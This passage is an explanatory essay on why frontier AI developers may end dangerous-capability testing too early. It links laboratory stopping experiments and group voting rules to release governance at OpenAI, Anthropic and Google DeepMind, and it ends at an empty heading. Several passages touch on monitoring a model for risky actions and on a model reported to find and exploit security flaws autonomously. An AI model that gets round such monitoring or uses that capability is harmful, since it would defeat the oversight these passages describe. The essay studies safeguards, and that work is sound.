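# When Labs Stop Testing: The Information-Stopping Account of Bikeshedding and Frontier Model Releases

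## Release decisions and the claim about stopping too early

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. When testing ends, the company releases the model, withholds it, or releases it with added safeguards such as misuse filters and limits on who gets access. A company that stops testing too early may miss a dangerous ability and release the model with safeguards meant for a less capable model.

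Research on individual decisions gives one reason to expect AI companies to stop testing too early. In a laboratory experiment by Descamps, Massoni and Page (2021), reported in *Learning to hesitate*, people gathered too little information when they should have gathered a lot, and too much when they should have gathered little. If people at AI companies make the same error, they will test too little before the releases that need the most testing and waste time on minor ones.

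The right remedy depends on whether this is the real cause. Better judgement about when to stop would help if the testing team misjudged it, but not if managers fixed the launch date before testing began, because then the team did not choose when to stop.

### Parkinson's committee

Long before the experiment, people suspected that large decisions are rushed and small ones drawn out. In *Parkinson's Law*, his 1957 satire on administration, the naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson imagined a finance committee of eleven considering a £10 million atomic reactor. Four members, including the chairman, do not know what a reactor is, and three more do not know what it is for. Only two have any idea what one should cost. One of them grumbles about the choice of contractors. The other, Mr Brickworth, distrusts the round figure and could say a great deal, but his colleagues cannot read the blueprint.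 He would have to start by explaining what a reactor is to people who would never admit they did not know. He says nothing, and the committee approves the reactor in two and a half minutes.

Item ten is a £350 bicycle shed for the clerical staff. The members argue for 45 minutes about whether the roof should be aluminium, asbestos or galvanized iron, and whether the staff need a shed at all. This may save £50. They then spend an hour and a quarter discussing coffee for another committee's meetings. The coffee costs £21 a year, and they end by asking for more information and postponing the decision.

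Parkinson called this the Law of Triviality: the larger the sum, the less time a committee spends on it. He made up the committee and its timings, so the story is not evidence that real committees behave this way, but it does offer a social explanation. Everyone can picture a bicycle shed and join the discussion. Members who said nothing about the reactor worry that they haven't contributed enough, and the shed gives them a chance to show they are paying attention. Brickworth has the knowledge needed to decide on the reactor, but keeps quiet because of who the other members are.

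The shed gave the habit its modern name, bikeshedding, which the Danish programmer Poul-Henning Kamp made popular among software developers in 1999.

### An explanation without a committee

Wikipedia's *Law of triviality* offers the information-stopping account of bikeshedding alongside Parkinson's explanation. Anyone gathering information for a decision has to keep judging whether they have enough, and sometimes they get it wrong. A big decision calls for a long search, which gives people more time to stop too soon by mistake. On a small decision, where they should stop early, they may ponder for too long. The account doesn't depend on embarrassment or an audience, so a person deciding alone would show the same pattern.

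An invented example shows how the mechanism works. Suppose a tester reviews the evidence at the end of each day and has a 5 percent chance each time of wrongly concluding that it is enough. On a job that needs five days, the tester finishes about 81 percent of the time and loses half a day of testing on average. On a job that needs 40 days, the tester finishes only about 14 percent of the time and stops after 17 days on average. The tester is equally careful on both jobs but has more chances to stop too early on the longer one. A job that needs only one day cannot end early, so the only possible mistake is to continue for too long.

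The account is an interpretation of one experiment. Wikipedia cites only Descamps and colleagues for it, and they do not cite Parkinson, though they do cite a 2012 paper on how trivial choices draw people in. They also did not vary how much was at stake. In the working paper behind the article, *Learning to hesitate* (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2019), a correct guess always earned $20, while each piece of information cost 10 cents, 50 cents or $1. The "big" decision was the one with cheap information, where it paid to gather a lot.

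In theory, a large prize and a low price of information are interchangeable. For someone who only wants the highest expected payoff, the best time to stop depends on the ratio of the prize to the price, so multiplying the prize by ten has the same effect as dividing the price by ten. Applying the result to releases requires the further assumption that real people also treat a large prize and a low price alike.

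The cause of the pattern is also less settled than the pattern itself. Bouhlel (2019) ran a separate experiment and likewise found that people searched too much when the cost was high and too little when it was low. But Descamps and colleagues changed their favoured explanation between drafts, from confirmation bias (giving extra weight to evidence that fits what one already believes) in 2019 to "Fechner" errors (random mistakes of judgement) by 2021. The information-stopping account follows the later version.

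A rival theory predicts a similar pattern without assuming any mistakes. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) models a decision-maker who dislikes not knowing the odds and plans for the worst case. This person tends to investigate too long when uncertainty is modest and may stop too soon when it is high. So even if a laboratory chose to end its tests early before a major release, that alone would not show that its staff had made a stopping error.

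### How a test result becomes a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause severe harm or seriously help someone cause it. A success is easier to interpret than a failure, because a model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, while a model that fails may lack it or the testers may not have drawn it out. Drawing it out, called elicitation, involves better prompts, software tools, extra training and more computing time.

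Hurried elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In the published history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have missed much.

The Responsible Scaling Policy is a safety framework, a developer's written policy on which safeguards each level of capability requires. Such frameworks now have some legal weight. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

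OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, April 2025) shows how test results feed into release decisions. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones.

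AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, lists the consequences for each area. A model that reaches High in biology needs security controls, and also misuse safeguards if OpenAI wants to offer it to the public. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. AI Lab Watch also notes that the framework gives no details of the capability tests. OpenAI thus committed to safeguards if it finds a High capability, but said much less about how thoroughly it would test for one.

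In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) outlines safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment once outsiders have it.

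The public usually learns the outcome from a system card, in which the developer reports on a model's tests and safeguards and says whether it thinks the model has crossed a threshold. That judgment can be close. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When no single result is decisive, someone has to decide that the evidence is good enough.

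### Four ways testing can end

Testing can end because someone judges that enough is known. They look at the evidence, conclude that another week would not change the decision, and stop. The ideal version of this is optimal stopping, which means gathering information for as long as the next piece is worth more than it costs. The information-stopping account applies to this ending and to no other. (Who that someone is inside a company, and whether it is one person at all, is a complication of its own.)

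Testing can also end because of a deadline, whether set by a product launch or by the developer's own policy. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company's staff ran three days over and used the time to improve their elicitation. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The testers wanted more time than the schedule allowed, so they had not decided too soon that they knew enough.

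The account depends on many judgements made during a search, each of which could be wrong. Whoever chose the three months may well have misjudged how long testing takes, but that was a single forecast, made before any results were in.

A developer can instead assume the model is dangerous and add safeguards without waiting for an answer. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions while the evaluations continued. Stopping evaluations early does far less damage once a developer has put in place the safeguards that the worst answer would require. However, monitoring takes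 extra computing, which OpenAI estimated at about a fifth of the amount used by the work it covered.

Finally, a test can find the danger. Twenty-five days after that first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further evaluations had led the company to believe Astra does meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A finding like that leaves little for more testing on the same question to decide, so a test period that ends this way may be very short without anyone having made a mistake.

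### What would count against the account

If the account holds for AI developers, then among releases where someone judged that enough was known, those that needed more testing should fall further short of it. A model that needed two weeks of tests might get most of them, while one that needed six months would get far less than it needed. Minor releases should get more testing than they need.

This is a weaker claim than Parkinson's. His committee spends less time on the reactor than on the shed, but people in the experiment gathered more information when more was needed. They gathered about nine pieces where the best strategy took 19 on average, and about four where one was enough. So the account can still hold if a developer tests its flagship model for longer than a small update. Checking it requires comparing the testing a release got with the testing it needed.

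The prediction fails if major releases get roughly the testing they need, or if minor releases fall just as far short. It also fails if minor releases go out with hardly any tests, which is quite possible. Parkinson supposed something similar about committees. Below a certain sum, his "point of vanishing interest", members would find an item beneath their notice and approve it as quickly as the reactor. And if every shortened test before a major release was shortened to meet a launch date, the account may be true of people in laboratory experiments but explain nothing about AI companies.

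It is hard to judge how much testing a release needed without relying on how the release turned out. The amount depends on the harm at stake, the drawbacks of another week's delay, and how much another week of tests would probably reveal, not on the importance of the release alone. A very consequential model may need only a few days of tests if the danger is plain from the start, and in that case the account gives no reason to expect too little testing.

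## The urn experiment on when people stop gathering information

Descamps and colleagues gave 162 students at an Australian university a guessing game with two urns. One urn held six white balls and four black ones, and the other held four white and six black. A computer chose an urn at random and drew balls from it one at a time, putting each back before the next draw. The student stopped the draws whenever they liked and guessed which urn it was. A right guess earned 20 Australian dollars and a wrong one earned nothing.

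Each ball cost 10 cents for 57 of the students, 50 cents for 52 and $1 for 53. Everyone played 80 rounds, with $10 to spend on balls in each, and learned after every round whether they had guessed right. At the end the computer picked one round at random and paid the student for that round only, so it made sense to take every round seriously. The contents of the urns, the balls drawn so far and the possible winnings stayed on the screen, so nobody had to rely on memory.

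Outside a laboratory, it is very hard to tell whether someone has stopped gathering information at the wrong time. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) points out that optimal stopping alone puts almost no restrictions on observed behavior, because nearly any mixture of long and short searches could be right for somebody with suitable costs. A company's testing times alone therefore can't reveal a stopping error. In the urn game, the researchers knew what each ball cost, how much it revealed and what a right guess was worth, so they could work out when each student should have stopped.

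### When to stop

The method goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 studied how long to keep collecting observations before choosing between two hypotheses. In his sequential probability ratio test, each observation raises or lowers a running score, depending on which hypothesis explains it better and by how much. Collection stops when the score crosses an upper or lower limit. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. A year later, Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick solved the problem for someone who starts with a belief about which hypothesis is true and updates it as evidence arrives.

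A black ball is one and a half times as likely to come from the mostly black urn as from the other, so each black ball multiplies the odds on that urn by 1.5 and each white ball divides them by 1.5. The score therefore depends only on the lead, which is how many more balls of one colour than of the other have appeared. Two black balls and no white ones are as informative as eleven black and nine white. A lead of three gives odds of 3.4 to 1, or a 23 percent chance of guessing wrong, and a lead of five gives odds of 7.6 to 1, or a 12 percent chance.

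The same figures give the average number of balls needed to reach a given lead. Since 60 percent of balls point to the right urn and 40 percent point to the wrong one, each draw moves the count an average of 0.2 balls toward the right urn. A search that stops at a lead of five ends with the right urn ahead 88 percent of the time and the wrong urn ahead 12 percent of the time. The count therefore ends an average of 3.84 balls toward the right urn, which takes an average of 19.2 draws at 0.2 balls per draw.

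The expected payoff is $20 times the chance of being right, minus the cost of the balls:

| Stop at a lead of | Chance of a wrong guess | Average draws | Payoff at 10 cents a ball | Payoff at 50 cents | Payoff at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.0 | $11.90 | $11.50 | $11.00 |
| 2 | 31% | 3.8 | $13.46 | $11.92 | $10.00 |
| 3 | 23% | 8.1 | $14.61 | $11.36 | $7.29 |
| 4 | 16% | 13.4 | $15.36 | $10.00 | $3.30 |
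| 5 | 12% | 19.2 | $15.75 | $8.08 | –$1.51 |
| 6 | 8% | 25.2 | $15.87 | $5.81 | –$6.77 |

These figures ignore the $10 limit on spending, which would have cut off the longest searches at the higher prices. At $1 a ball, the student should look at one ball and guess. At 50 cents, they should wait for a lead of two. At 10 cents, Descamps and colleagues say the best lead is five. By this arithmetic, a lead of six earns 12 cents more, but the students stopped so far short of either that the difference hardly matters.

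When balls cost 10 cents each, stopping at a lead of three saves about 11 balls, or $1.10, but it nearly doubles the chance of a wrong guess, which costs $2.24 on average.

### What the students did

The students drew too few balls when balls were cheap and too many when they were expensive:

| Price of a ball | Best lead | Students' average lead | Best average draws | Students' average draws | Best average payoff | Students' average payoff |
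|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 5 | 2.85 | 19.1 | 9.42 | $15.65 | $13.61 |
| 50 cents | 2 | 2.27 | 3.84 | 6.55 | $11.42 | $10.15 |
| $1 | 1 | 1.74 | 1 | 4.19 | $10.47 | $7.96 |

The researchers' own figures for the best payoffs, used here, are lower than the calculated ones by 10 cents, 50 cents and 53 cents respectively. By the researchers' figures, the students gave up between 10 and 25 percent of what they could have earned. The students took more than twice as many balls at a price of 10 cents as at $1, but the best strategy was to take 19 times as many at the lower price.

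Stopping points varied widely around the averages. Only 6.8 percent of decisions came at exactly the right moment, and 23.5 percent came within one draw of it. A student who always stopped at a lead of exactly three would have made $14.61 with 10-cent balls. The students averaged nearly that lead but made a dollar less, because they stopped some searches with hardly any lead. About half of their loss came from this inconsistency and the rest from stopping too soon on average.

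Each student saw only one price, so the experiment found that one group stopped too soon and other groups stopped too late, not that the same person makes both mistakes. The information-stopping account holds only if the same testers, or at least the same company, make both.

Practice helped more when balls cost more. Students who paid $1 a ball ended the 80 rounds about one draw away from the best number. Those who paid 50 cents improved but still drew too many. Those who paid 10 cents did not improve, perhaps because they could learn so little from the feedback. Someone who stops at a lead of three will guess wrong about 18 times in 80 rounds, compared with nine times for someone who waits for a lead of five. A student could easily blame the nine extra wrong guesses on bad luck, but the loss from buying an unnecessary $1 ball is easier to notice. AI developers get fewer chances to learn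 than these students did, since none has made 80 major releases under similar conditions.

Descamps and colleagues also described the prize in two ways. Some students were told they would win $20 for a right guess, while others received $20 at the start and lost it if they guessed wrong. The two groups drew similar numbers of balls. With 10-cent balls, the first group averaged 9.24 draws and the second 9.49, and the differences were not statistically significant at any price. People often feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so the second description might have been expected to raise the stakes and lead to more draws. This was the closest the experiment came to changing the stakes, but it is weak evidence about their effect. If the price of a ball also felt like a loss, the cost of searching grew along with the prize and the best time to stop stayed the same.

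### How random mistakes shorten long searches

The published version of Descamps and colleagues' paper attributes the pattern to Fechner errors. In this model, a person compares the value of stopping with the value of continuing, and each comparison includes a random error. The person often chooses wrongly when the two values are close, but rarely when they are far apart.

In a cruder model, a person aims for a lead of five but has a 5 percent chance of stopping by mistake after each ball. Only 38 percent of people would get past draw 19 without such a mistake. The average search would fall from 19.2 draws to 11.0, and fewer than half of searches would reach a lead of five. With a 7 percent chance of a mistake, the average would be 9.4 draws, which matches the students' average.

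Someone who wrongly takes another 10-cent ball loses 10 cents and can then stop, but someone who wrongly stops can't resume. Long searches will therefore tend to end early, even if people are as likely to continue by mistake as to stop by mistake.

When one ball is enough, nearly every mistake makes the search longer. Such a mistake is tempting because, by the arithmetic above, taking a second $1 ball and then playing correctly lowers the expected payoff by only 52 cents.

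Random mistakes explain the direction of the students' errors better than their size. Someone who tossed a coin after each ball to decide whether to stop would take two balls on average, or a little over two if they always took another ball when the colours were tied. The students who paid $1 a ball took 4.19 on average. Balanced random mistakes can't produce an average that high in people who care only about their expected payoff. The game may have added to the total, because a new ball appeared every two seconds until the student stopped, and a moment's hesitation cost a dollar. By the final rounds the average had fallen to about two, which random mistakes can explain.

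The crude model, with its constant 7 percent error rate, also fits badly when balls are cheap. It predicts that 37 percent of searches would reach the lead of five, but only 13 percent of decisions in that group came within one draw of the right moment. Fechner errors fit better here because they become less likely as the loss from a mistake grows. Compared with waiting for a lead of five, a person who guesses with no lead gives up $5.75 on average. The loss falls to $1.14 at a lead of three and 39 cents at a lead of four. Most mistaken stops should therefore come when the person is fairly sure but not sure enough. This is also the more worrying case for a testing team, because a team is more likely to stop by mistake when the evidence looks fairly good than to release a model after one test.

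### Confirmation bias and the choice of remedy

The 2019 version of the paper tested several other explanations. Risk aversion could make people stop early with cheap balls, but it could explain the long searches only if the students who paid more for balls had quite different attitudes to risk, and a separate test found no such difference. Regret at having passed up a good moment to stop could explain long searches, but Descamps and colleagues had to assume far stronger regret at $1 a ball than at 10 cents. Looking only one step ahead would have led everyone to take a single ball at every price. Students also did not settle on a fixed number of balls, since nobody stopped at the same point in all 80 rounds.

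Confirmation bias explained the students' choices better. The researchers estimated that students gave a ball supporting the urn they already favoured, on average, 1.7 to 1.9 times the weight of a ball of the other colour. Suppose six black and four white balls have appeared. The chance that the urn is the mostly black one is 69 percent, but a student who counts each black ball as 1.9 will put it at 95 percent. This can lead to both errors. The first few balls seem more informative than they are, so the student is willing to pay a dollar each for them. Later the student feels almost certain and sees little reason to pay even 10 cents for another. With this bias included, about three-quarters of decisions came within one ball of what would have been best if the student's distorted beliefs had been true. However, the researchers chose the strength of the bias separately for each student to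 match that student's choices, which makes the close fit less impressive.

Other experiments have found the opposite bias. *Active information sampling in health and disease*, a review of how people gather information, describes early work in which people watched a light go on and off and had to infer the underlying probabilities. They gathered more information than they needed. The review reports the interpretation that new evidence changed their beliefs too little, and concludes that whether people gather too much or too little information depends on the task.

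The remedy depends on why people stop. If they stop through random mistakes, asking for a second, independent judgement works very well. Someone who has to conclude twice that the evidence is enough, with a 5 percent chance of error each time, has a 1 in 400 chance of stopping by mistake at each draw, so 95 percent of such searches get past draw 19. With confirmation bias, the second judgement is likely to repeat the first, because the person still favours the same urn and still overcounts the balls that support it. A testing team that expects its model to be safe might likewise treat every task the model fails as strong evidence of safety, however often somebody asks the team to check its conclusion. It would do better to have people who don't share that expectation weigh the results.

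A rule written before the first draw, such as "stop at a lead of five", helps against either cause if people apply it to the actual count. Planning ahead may also change behaviour for other reasons. *Over and Under Commitment from Experience* (2021) notes that some studies find people stopping too late while others find them giving up too early, and examines whether the difference depends partly on whether people decide step by step or plan in advance. But the urn rule is easy to write only because everyone knows how strong the evidence from each ball is, whereas a team testing a new model has to estimate this for each result.

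### From cheap balls to high stakes

The information-stopping account applies a result about cheap information to important decisions. In theory, a larger prize has the same effect on when to stop as a lower price. The expected payoff is *S* × *P* – *c* × *N*, where *S* is the prize, *P* the chance of being right, *c* the price of a ball and *N* the average number of balls. Multiplying both *S* and *c* by ten multiplies every payoff by ten, so a person who doesn't mind risk should stop at a lead of five whether playing for $200 with $1 balls or for $20 with 10-cent balls.

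Descamps and colleagues never changed the prize, but *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice* (Hau, Pleskac and colleagues, 2008) found that people gather more information when more is at stake. Students at the University of Basel chose between two decks of cards with unknown payoffs. Before the draw that counted, they could turn over as many cards as they liked, spending only time. In the first study, each point was worth about 4 US cents, and the median student turned over 11 cards per problem. In the second, with different students, each point was worth ten times as much, and the median rose to 33.

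It is harder to tell whether the students gathered enough information, because no one knows how much they valued their time. Tripling the search when the stake is ten times larger can be roughly right. In the urn game, cutting the price of a draw from 10 cents to 1 cent would raise the average number of draws under the best strategy to about 59, from 19 when stopping at a lead of five or 25 at a lead of six. Once a person is nearly certain, each further ball is worth little even when a lot is at stake. The second study also asked students to report what they had seen and estimate how often each result appeared, which may have encouraged them to turn over more cards.

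Even the larger samples were too small to show some students the rare outcome that most problems included, such as a large win that came up one time in ten. The rare outcome was missing from 50 percent of the low-stakes searches and 25 percent of the high-stakes ones. When Hau and colleagues made a third group turn over 100 cards, the figure fell to 10 percent. The choices of students who learned the odds from cards differed from those of students who read the odds by an average of 27 percentage points at low stakes, 13 at high stakes and 17 with 100 cards. Larger samples were more accurate, but beyond a point they did not bring students' choices closer to those of people who knew the odds.

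The low-stakes study also offers some evidence against the idea that people linger over small decisions. Students ignored one or both decks completely in 36 of 264 trials, which Hau and colleagues attributed to the low pay.

Much larger stakes have little effect on the quality of people's judgement. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) raised the reward for correct answers a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. Their 1,236 participants, college students in Nairobi, worked on problems that commonly produce mistakes, such as judging probabilities, where people often ignore how common something was to begin with. Very high rewards made people take 40 percent longer, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. This makes it doubtful that a company's testers would stop making errors of judgement just because a release is important. The result doesn't tell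 us how many balls people would draw for a month's income, because the problems didn't involve deciding when to stop gathering information.

Some of the best support for the account comes from a different stopping problem, in which people see options one at a time and decide when to accept one. Costa and Averbeck found that people looked at more options when sequences were longer, but fell further short of the ideal search. *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions* repeated the comparison with sequences of 10 and 14 options and again found that people looked further in the longer ones. It also found that they hardly changed how far they looked when only the top three options were rewarded, although the ideal strategy was then to look at more. People fell short when they had reason to search for longer, even though the price of information had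 not dropped.

### Harder questions

Important decisions are often complicated too, and complexity doesn't have the same effect as a low price or a high stake. In the urn game, the question gets harder as the urns become more alike. With the prize fixed at $20 and the price at 10 cents a draw, the best strategy takes about four draws on average when the urns are split 90 to 10, 19 at 60 to 40, and about 23 at 55 to 45. But at 51 to 49 it takes just one, because each ball reveals so little that a longer search costs more than it gains.

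A difficult question may therefore warrant a long search or almost none. If a developer's tests can barely distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, running them for another month may be a waste of time, and the developer needs better tests or stronger safeguards instead.

Complexity can also make people worse at using the time they take. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) compared chess players' moves with the best available ones and found that complexity reduced the quality of moves more when players spent longer on them. Descamps and colleagues note that slow decisions can be less accurate even when people stop at the right time, because the search lasts longest when the evidence is mixed. The extra thinking time may therefore not have caused the bad moves. Similarly, a long test period before a release that goes badly does not prove that the testing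 was careless, or that it lasted long enough.

### How much evidence people expect to use

The urn experiment measured when people stopped buying information, but they may make up their minds well before that. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018) reports seven studies in which people expected themselves and others to weigh more evidence than they actually did, in decisions ranging from judging peers to choosing political candidates. Holzmeister and colleagues replicated this finding in 2024, in a project where 14 of 26 replications succeeded.

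Klein and O'Brien found that people also often pay for too much information, for instance by overvaluing long trial periods, because they don't foresee how soon they will reach a conclusion. In Chicago Booth's *Why people make up their minds sooner than they realize*, O'Brien said it is hard to know in advance which judgements need a lot of information and which need little.

People with too little information may also not notice that anything is missing. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave some of their 1,261 participants all the relevant information about an imaginary situation and gave others about half of it. Those with half still assumed they knew enough to decide. Similarly, in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, brief information about a set of illnesses made people overconfident about diagnosing them, which affected how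 willing they were to look for more. These errors all push people towards thinking they have enough information, unlike the random errors in the published urn paper. Asking the same people to confirm their judgement would therefore do little to correct these errors.

For AI developers, Klein and O'Brien's result also means that the length of a test period can overstate how much evidence went into a decision. A company might run all six weeks of its planned tests but decide after the first two that it will release the model. It would not formally have stopped early, but the last four weeks of results would have had little chance of changing the decision.

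## The experiment on groups and voting rules

The students in the urn experiment decided alone, but at an AI company several people usually have a say in when testing ends. *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2025) compared people searching alone with groups of three. The results depended on how many members had to agree before the search could stop.

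A computer picked one of two jars at random, and participants guessed which. A right guess earned $2. Evidence arrived continuously, and each minute of waiting cost 40 cents. Groups had three members, who each paid that cost and earned the same reward. They all saw the same evidence and each other's votes. Under majority rule, the search ended as soon as two members voted for the same jar, while under unanimity all three had to vote for it. In the working paper by Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (2022), 34 people played alone, 48 under majority rule and 48 under unanimity. Everyone played 30 rounds, and the groups changed each round.

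The screen showed the probability that each jar was the right one, so nobody had to work out what the evidence meant. Participants were therefore unlikely to show the confirmation bias that may have misled the students in the urn experiment.

The best strategy was to wait until one jar was 81 percent likely. By the paper's formula, going from 77 to 81 percent takes about 10 more seconds on average, which costs 7 cents and adds 8 cents to the expected prize. Going from 81 to 85 percent also adds 8 cents but costs 9. Since all three members had the same information and interests, the voting rule should in theory have made no difference.

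| Who could end the search | Average certainty at the end | Average time | Average payoff per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 77% | 34 seconds | $1.30 |
| Two out of three | 73% | 23 seconds | $1.30 |
| All three | 82% | 47 seconds | $1.32 |
| Best strategy | 81% | 39 seconds | $1.36 |

After adjusting for the luck of the draw, unanimous groups earned only about two cents a round more than the alternatives, and without that adjustment even this difference was not statistically clear. The gap in accuracy was much larger. Majority groups had an expected error rate of 27 percent, compared with 18 percent for unanimous groups. As Reshidi and colleagues point out, accuracy is the natural measure when a few people pay for the search and a large population lives with the decision. That describes dangerous-capability tests fairly well, although the public also loses something when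 a useful model arrives late.

### Long searches and falling standards

The people who played alone stopped slightly early, which is roughly what the urn result would suggest. It was best to stop at 81 percent certainty, which is between the best levels for 10-cent and 50-cent balls in the urn experiment. Students stopped much too early with 10-cent balls and too late with 50-cent balls. But Reshidi and colleagues used only one price, so their experiment can't show whether people gather too much information when it is expensive.

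Unlike the urn experiment, this one shows how the same people behaved in both quick rounds, in which the evidence soon reached 81 percent, and slow ones. In the last 15 rounds, people playing alone stopped at an average of 81 percent in quick rounds, as they should have, and at 75 percent in slow ones. Majority groups stopped at 77 and 70 percent, and unanimous groups at 85 and 82. People therefore fell further short when they needed to search for longer, as the information-stopping account predicts. The account also predicts that people linger over short searches, but only the unanimous groups did.

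Part of the shortfall arose because participants' standards fell over time. A person playing alone was about as likely to stop at 76 percent after a minute as at 80 percent at the start. Fechner errors don't predict this, because at 80 percent the choice is equally close after ten seconds and after a minute. The participants seem to have grown impatient or less willing to add to what they had already spent. A testing team in its third month might lower its standards in the same way, rather than stop early through random mistakes.

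The 2022 paper also describes a version in which people had to choose how long to search before starting. The best choice was 30 seconds. People alone chose 42 on average, majority groups waited 36, and unanimous groups waited 40. Committing in advance turned a slight tendency to stop early into a clear tendency to search for too long, which matters for proposals to set mandatory waiting times. Certainty at the end of the fixed searches also varied much more, because nobody could stop when the answer became obvious or continue when it was still unclear.

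### Why majority groups hurried

Majority rule would shorten some searches even if nobody changed their behaviour, because two votes are enough and the group needn't wait for its most cautious member. To measure this effect, Reshidi and colleagues built simulated trios from people who had played alone. The simulated unanimous groups closely matched the real ones, so people under unanimity were behaving much as they would have on their own. Real majority groups, however, stopped sooner than the simulated ones. When the first vote came at even odds, the second voter in a simulated trio waited for about 19 more percentage points of certainty, compared with about four in a real majority group.

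The researchers suggest two reasons. People may want a say, and under majority rule whoever waits longest never gets one. Parkinson's committee members had a similar motive, but it made their discussion of the bicycle shed longer. Alternatively, a careful member may expect the other two to lower their standards soon and see little point in holding out. The experiment doesn't show which reason matters more, but it does count against a third familiar idea, that people in groups try to avoid responsibility. If that were so, participants would have voted early under unanimity to avoid casting the deciding vote, but they didn't.

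The groups were also much simpler than a company. The members were equals with identical interests, they couldn't talk, and no one could order anyone else to vote.

### Independent mistakes and shared ones

Voting rules also matter because they determine how many people have to be wrong at once for a test to end by mistake. Suppose three people review a test every week, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly wanting to stop. The chance of stopping by mistake is 14 percent a week if any one of them can end the test (1 – 0.95³), and about 0.01 percent if all three must agree (0.05³).

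| Who can end the test | Mistaken end in a given week | Within ten weeks, if people reconsider each week | Within ten weeks, if they never change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Any one of three | 14% | 79% | 79% |
| Two out of three | 0.7% | 7% | 35% |
| All three | 0.01% | 0.1% | 6% |

The weekly figures apply if people who wrongly wanted to stop last week reconsider this week. The last column applies if they don't reconsider, so that mistaken votes accumulate until there are enough to stop. The truth is probably in between. In about 85 percent of the experiment's group rounds, no one voted more than once, though those rounds usually ended within a minute.

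The protection also depends on people making their mistakes independently. Suppose each person is still wrong 5 percent of the time, but a fifth of those mistakes have a common cause, such as a reassuring early result, that makes all three wrongly want to stop in the same week. This happens in 1 percent of weeks, so the chance that a unanimous vote ends the test by mistake rises from 0.0125 percent a week to about 1 percent, roughly 80 times as high. If all their mistakes are shared, the chance rises to 5 percent, and three people are no safer than one. A launch date that everyone has accepted or a general belief in the company that the model is safe can cause shared mistakes.

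Requiring unanimity to stop can prolong testing that should end. If each of the three voters has a 5 percent chance each week of wrongly wanting to continue, the chance that at least one of them prolongs the test is 14 percent a week. That risk may be acceptable before a major release, but for a minor update it would add to the lingering that the information-stopping account predicts.

### Who can end testing at three developers

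Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, created under the first version, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, decides whether to release the model. The board can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. This arrangement most resembles one person playing alone with advisers in the room. The advisers can ask for more testing, but the person deciding can end it without their agreement.

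The board's power to overrule makes the arrangement somewhat more like unanimity, but inaction has the opposite effect. According to Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues' *Online Appendix for "Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups"* (2024), every round of the experiment began with all members set to "wait", and the search continued until enough of them voted to end it. At OpenAI, a release that the chief executive has approved goes ahead unless the board steps in, so a director who is busy or hears about the decision late has in effect voted to stop testing.

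The board's mistakes may not be independent of management's either. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, nine of the 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, also sit on the company's board. The critics see a conflict of interest, because the same people answer for the nonprofit's mission and for investors' returns. These directors are likely to feel some of the same pressure to launch as the chief executive, though the overlap doesn't show that they would approve a release too early.

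The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They drew on feedback from inside and outside the company. Before releasing the model, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors, but they did not need approval from either. If both officers had to agree, the voting rule was unanimity with two voters. But two senior people at the same company read the same test reports and know the same launch plans, so they are likely to share some mistakes.

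Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reached a critical capability level, the company could make it generally available only after an appropriate governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council, had judged the case for its safety adequate. The framework did not say how such a body votes, so its process could resemble either majority rule or unanimity. In the experiment, groups deciding by majority rule were hastier than people deciding alone, so giving a decision to a committee does not in itself make it more careful.

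At all three companies, the people who run the tests mostly provide evidence and advice. A tester who wants another month of testing has to persuade someone with the power to delay the release.

### Outside evaluators with access but no vote

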